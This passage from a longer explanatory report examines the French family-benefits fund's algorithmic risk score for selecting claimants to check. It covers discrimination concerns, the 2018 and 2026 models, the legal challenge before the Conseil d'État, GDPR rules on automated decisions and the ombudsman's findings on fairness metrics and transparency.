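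It is harder to establish whether the CNAF needed to send so many of its inspectors to poor claimants. The CNAF could have tested this by removing income and employment from the model and counting how many more overpayments the model missed. If the increase was small, the heavier burden on poor claimants would be hard to justify. Toubon's report contains no such comparison, so he showed a serious risk of indirect discrimination but did not prove that it occurred.

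### Random checks and the replies to Toubon

Toubon suggested random checks, which would be less effective but would treat all claimants equally. He wrote that the DNLF acknowledged this while regretting the cost. But the passage he quoted comes from a DNLF note on how to estimate the amount of fraud, and is not about equal treatment. The DNLF accepted that random checks avoid the bias of looking only at suspicious files, but objected that carrying out very large numbers of checks would be difficult and expensive and would bring only a moderate benefit.

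The objection about yield is a strong one. In 2010, before data mining spread to all CAFs, 20.6% of on-site checks revealed an overpayment, which averaged €2,379. In 2014 the rate was 38.1% and the average €3,071. The money identified per check therefore rose from about €490 to €1,170:

2010: 0.206 × €2,379 ≈ €490

2014: 0.381 × €3,071 ≈ €1,170

Better data and longer investigations also contributed to this increase. Still, the 2010 checks were not random either, and purely random checks would probably have found even less. Random checks might have covered their cost, which one inspector put at €145 for a home visit, but inspectors would have visited many more people whose files were in order.

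These objections are much weaker against running a small programme of random checks alongside targeted ones, as the CNAF already did. If it had published the results of its 10,500 random checks by income, family situation and birthplace, outsiders could have compared each group's actual rate of overpayments with how often CAFs checked that group. That would have addressed Toubon's concern while keeping the extra money that targeting brought in.

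The CNAF could also have used data mining to find people who were missing out on benefits. Pierre Collinet, one of its statisticians, regretted in 2013 that it used the technique mainly for control. He said that cost, unsuitable databases and concern for claimants' privacy had delayed its wider use.

In his fourth recommendation, Toubon asked the DNLF to consider alternatives to data mining that would better guarantee equal treatment, and the CNAF to stop targeting people born outside the EU. The Défenseur des droits' 2019 review lists only the request to the CNAF and gives no reply from the DNLF.

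The CNAF replied that birth outside the EU was "no longer" a criterion for triggering a check, and that its targeting algorithm was now neutral. "No longer" implies that birthplace was once a criterion, though not necessarily in the model. The review does not record what the CNAF meant by "neutral". An algorithm that ignores birthplace can still give higher scores to lone parents and people on low incomes.

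## The dispute over the CAF risk score since 2017

The CNAF had assured Toubon's office that its algorithm was now neutral, but outsiders could not verify this because the CNAF refused to release the code of the model it was using. It published the code of a new model only in January 2026. That month, ten organisations joined fifteen others in a case against the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

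### The models of 2018 and 2026

The CNAF used its 2018 model until January 2026, when an updated version replaced it. Both models are used to identify files likely to contain a large and lasting overpayment, which the CNAF defines as at least €600 over six months. According to the Défenseur des droits, CNAF statisticians built both models from nationally representative surveys of files.

A household that receives €80 a month in housing aid cannot reach this threshold, because even if it was entitled to nothing, it would have been overpaid only €480 after six months. A household living on the RSA can reach it within two months. The models will therefore tend to give high scores to people who depend on larger benefits, even if those people make mistakes no more often than others. There is still a reasonable case for the threshold, since larger overpayments cost more public money and a lower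 threshold would expose people to checks over trivial sums.

The CNAF changed the model partly because of a reform of income declarations. Since March 2025, CAFs have pre-filled claimants' quarterly declarations with data from employers and welfare bodies. Claimants can correct the figures, but the CNAF's ethics committee heard in October 2025 that they rarely do so and are usually wrong when they do. According to the committee's minutes (CNAF, 2025), for example, a household that reports €150 less than the pre-filled amount in at least two declarations is 2.9 times as likely to have the kind of overpayment the model is designed to detect. A claimant who correctly fixes her employer's mistake twice could therefore receive a higher risk score than one who leaves it uncorrected.

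Until March 2027 the CNAF will combine two models, one that takes account of the pre-filled declarations and one that does not. CAFs can look back two years for overpayments, so a check in 2026 may still cover months before the reform. Each month's score weights the two models in proportion to the time each covers. On a strict calendar basis, they would have had equal weight in March 2026.

### How a score leads to a check

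Data mining accounted for 6.5% of the CAFs' document and on-site checks combined, a total that includes routine comparisons of declared income with tax and employment records. Its share of on-site checks alone was much higher, at nearly 52% in 2024, or about 47,000 of 91,000. This helps explain why a former CNAF director, quoted by a deputy in the Assemblée nationale, described data mining in June 2022 as the main source of files for checking.

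The CNAF insists that the score only helps staff to decide and that an employee starts every check. Yet its national instructions require CAFs to check every file that the algorithm selects. Files with the highest scores get an on-site check, and the other selected files get a document check.

In practice, staff have more freedom in choosing files for on-site checks than for document checks. For on-site checks, the head of the inspection service requests a certain number of files from a software tool, which lists those with the highest scores. The head then chooses among them, using criteria that the CNAF neither sets nor monitors. For document checks, an employee may start each check but has little say in whom she checks, because staff must work through the whole list, apart from exceptions such as files that a CAF has already checked.

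The CNAF does not tell inspectors a file's score or the suspected irregularity, so that they examine the whole situation neutrally. This would address the sociologists' earlier finding that inspectors treated selection as a sign of fraud. However, the Défenseur des droits has received complaints in which the inspector's report stated what the check was targeting.

The CNAF (2026) credits the score with 26% of the frauds that CAFs detect, four times its 6.5% share of checks. This difference may partly reflect the type of check, because data mining leads to many on-site checks, which are more thorough and probably find more fraud however a CAF chooses the file. A fairer test would compare on-site checks of high-scoring files with on-site checks of files that CAFs chose in other ways.

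### How the score became public

Two groups that support benefit claimants, Stop Contrôles and Changer de Cap, alerted the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net to the algorithm in 2022. When La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked the CNAF for details, the fund had already published online a statement and an opinion from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The association objected that these documents contained almost nothing about the variables or their weights.

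On 27 November 2023 it published an analysis of source code it had obtained. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale's records, each characteristic had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program added up the coefficients that applied to a household and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

If the conversion was the usual one for a logistic regression, the largest coefficient multiplied a household's odds of an overpayment by about 2.4 (e^0.89). A household that would otherwise have had a 10% risk would then have had one of about 21%:

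Odds before: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.111

Odds after: 0.111 × 2.435 ≈ 0.271

Risk after: 0.271 ÷ 1.271 ≈ 21%

No single characteristic was therefore enough to make an ordinary file look very risky, but several together could. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* lists poverty, receiving minimum benefits, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood among the factors that raised a score. These factors often occur together, so the same households would tend to accumulate points.

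An analysis of code shows how a characteristic changes the score when everything else stays the same. Finding out how many lone parents or disabled people end up with high scores also requires data on claimants. The code that La Quadrature du Net analysed in 2023 came from an earlier model than the one then in use, since the association was still asking for the 2018 model's code in January 2026. The association's findings are therefore good evidence about the earlier score but only indirect evidence about later ones.

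*Le Monde* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published their own investigation of the score in December 2023. Two months later, *Dématérialisation et CAF* (2024), an open letter published by the Roma rights collective Romeurope, called for an order requiring the CNAF to abandon the score and use checks to help people obtain their benefits rather than to recover as much money as possible.

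### The case before the Conseil d'État

In 2024, fifteen organisations asked the director of the CNAF to withdraw the score. They included La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France, a lawyers' union and associations for disabled people and the unemployed. He did not reply, and under French law his silence counted as a refusal from 16 September. The organisations challenged the refusal on 15 October, according to their reply brief, which the social workers' association ANAS has put online.

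One of their main claims concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In its *Schufa* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Romeurope cited this judgment against the CNAF in its letter, arguing that if a high score effectively determines who is checked, it may not matter that an employee formally starts the check.

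In November 2025, a working group of the CNAF's ethics committee heard that there was a "real risk" of a court treating the score as an automated decision if it was decisive, according to minutes published by the CNAF (2025). Staff must check every file on the document-check list, which makes this part of the organisations' claim fairly strong. The organisations must also show that a check affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. That is less certain, because a check does not itself change anyone's benefits, although it can lead to a debt or a penalty.

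They also argue that the CNAF processes far more personal data than it needs. According to La Quadrature du Net, the CNAF scores households containing more than 32 million people every month, although only a small minority of them face a check because of their score.

The discrimination claims concern the kind of harm that Toubon had feared. The organisations allege indirect discrimination against vulnerable groups, and direct discrimination against women because the score targets lone-parent families, most of which are headed by women. The direct claim is harder to establish, since a lone father would presumably get the same points. If it succeeded, though, the CNAF would have less room to justify the difference in treatment, because EU law is generally much stricter about direct discrimination.

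In December 2025 the organisations gave the court a study by the CNAF's own statistics department. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) maintains that the department recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in this study. The study could be the most important evidence in the case, since the CNAF can compare scores with real claimants' characteristics. But even if it shows that some groups get higher scores, the CNAF might still be able to justify the difference.

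The change of model has complicated the case. The organisations are challenging a refusal from 2024, when the CNAF was using the 2018 model. In observations filed in February 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) answered that the internal study covered both models. The organisations also argued, as a fallback, that the refusal had since become unlawful.

They also accused the CNAF of inconsistency over secrecy. On 20 January 2026, five days after publishing the current code, the CNAF defended keeping it secret, according to a copy of the observations published by Gisti, an association for immigrants' rights. The code's publication weakens any general argument that openness would make checks useless, but it does not show that the score is unlawful.

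The Conseil d'État asked the Défenseur des droits for observations, and the CNAF has responded to them. The ombudsman will publish its observations only after the ruling, so it is not yet known whether it considers the CNAF's score discriminatory. La Quadrature du Net wants the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the Union. The group expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling appears to have been published by early December.

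### The CNAF's case for the score

The CNAF also argues that the score can benefit claimants. In 2022 statements reproduced in Amnesty International's (2024) translation of the application, it said that the tool looks for overpayments, but that the resulting checks can also reveal money owed to people. A thorough check can do this, but both models choose files for their likely overpayments, so they will find underpaid claimants only to the extent that the same circumstances, such as irregular work, cause both kinds of error. The CNAF could support its argument by publishing how much it pays out after checks triggered by data mining.

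The CNAF's other main defence is that the score is now open to inspection. In its press file *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the fund emphasises that it excluded the most sensitive variables, chose a method it can explain and set up an ethics committee. The ombudsman acknowledges that the CNAF has published all the variables of the 2018 and 2026 models, as well as source code. Yet in February 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still waiting for the code of the 2018 model, which it had requested on 28 January.

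Publishing the code lets anyone calculate a score for an imaginary household, but outsiders cannot test the claim of discrimination without knowing how scores are distributed among real claimants. For that, the CNAF would also need to publish its internal study or equivalent figures.

### The ombudsman's findings on other algorithms

The Défenseur des droits left the CNAF's algorithm out of the 2026 report's analysis of discrimination because the court case was pending. The findings in that chapter concern other welfare bodies, but the ombudsman intended its method to apply to all of them.

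The method distinguishes over-targeting from over-checking. A group is over-targeted if an algorithm gives its members higher scores than other claimants. It is over-checked if those scores lead to more checks, which take up people's time and worry them even when their files are in order. Over-checking can occur even if staff have the final say, because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation more than their own judgment.

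The ombudsman found variables linked to protected traits in the other funds' algorithms. The pension fund's tool uses age, sex, address and family situation, and the MSA's also uses region of birth. The ombudsman asks for particularly strict justification if a variable has no direct connection with entitlement, describes a stable state such as nationality, or concerns something external to the claimant, such as their neighbourhood. By that standard, a fund could justify using a change in income more easily than residence in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, which La Quadrature du Net lists among the CNAF's risk factors.

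None of the funds covered by this analysis could show which groups its algorithm targeted. The health insurance fund ruled out discrimination without studying it. The MSA excluded nationality because of the risk of discrimination, but did not show that its remaining variables improved detection enough to justify their effects. The funds were also vague about whether they were looking for fraud, overpayments or money owed to claimants. The ombudsman recommends that they stop presenting fraud detection as the main purpose of their algorithms, since no algorithm can detect intent.

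The health insurance fund shows how much checks can burden people who have done nothing wrong. When it checks recipients of means-tested supplementary cover, it selects most of them using a risk score. It starts each check by asking the banks for twelve months of statements for everyone in the household. Only about 8% of these checks find an anomaly.

EU law requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they start data processing that poses a high risk to people's rights. The Défenseur des droits found that some bodies had not finished theirs, some had finished late, and others had not considered discrimination. It recommends regular evaluations using fairness metrics, which are statistical comparisons of how an algorithm treats different groups.

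These metrics can give conflicting answers. In this invented example, large overpayments are twice as common among lone parents:

| | Lone parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Files with a large overpayment | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, files the model flags | 150 | 75 |
| Other files the model flags by mistake | 80 | 90 |
| Share of all files flagged | 23% | 16.5% |
| Share of files without a large overpayment flagged by mistake | 10% | 10% |

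The model flags innocent files at the same rate in both groups, but it flags lone parents more often overall. A fund could cite the equal error rate to call the model fair, while a critic could call it unfair because of the overall rate. The ombudsman does not choose between these measures, but wants funds to justify the measures and groups they use. Otherwise a fund could report whichever result suited it.

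The ombudsman says its work on the subject began with the 2017 report, and repeats the report's criticism that funds preferred rationalising checks to preventing errors. It also returns to Toubon's findings on poorly explained decisions and unannounced home visits. But the chapter on discrimination by algorithms does not mention Toubon's argument about data mining.

### What funds must tell claimants

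If a French public body uses an algorithm to reach a decision about an individual, the law requires it to state this in the decision. If the person asks, the body must also explain what data it processed, how it processed them, and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision. It must publish the rules of its main algorithms online. All three duties exclude certain secrets protected by law.

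The Défenseur des droits found failings at every body it examined. The CNAF and the pension fund had added the information late or were still adding it, while the health insurance fund and the MSA denied that the rules applied to them. The ombudsman recommends that every decision sent to a claimant mention any use of an algorithm.

The disagreement is about what counts as a decision based on an algorithm. The Conseil d'État has ruled that the duty applies only if an individual decision was based wholly or partly on an algorithm. The ombudsman considers that the duty covers any case in which an algorithm helped to select the file. A fund could reply that it bases a demand for repayment on the inspector's findings, not on the score. But claimants then could not learn from the decision that an algorithm had selected them, so they could hardly contest the score.

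### More data mining or more random checks

The Cour des comptes has pushed for wider use of these tools. In 2023 it argued that detecting large or sophisticated frauds, including before payment, required more advanced data mining. In 2025 it added that the pension branch could find more fraudulent overpayments by using more large-scale data analysis and artificial intelligence. The CAFs detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, according to the CNAF, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but the totals do not show how much of the increase came from the new methods.

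Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to the government's bill on social and tax fraud that would have made checks random, without regard to income, family situation or benefits, unless there were signs of fraud. The ombudsman makes the more modest recommendation that funds keep some random checks alongside the targeted ones. These would help show whether a fund over-checks some groups, and would reveal errors the algorithm misses. The health insurance fund already checks some people at random for this reason.

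Abandoning the score would not by itself make selection neutral, because CAFs would still act on staff suspicions and outside reports. La Quadrature du Net (2026) brought a separate case in November 2026 over information exchanges between the police and welfare bodies. The association says that CAFs carry out several thousand checks a year at the request of the police, who do not have to give a reason.
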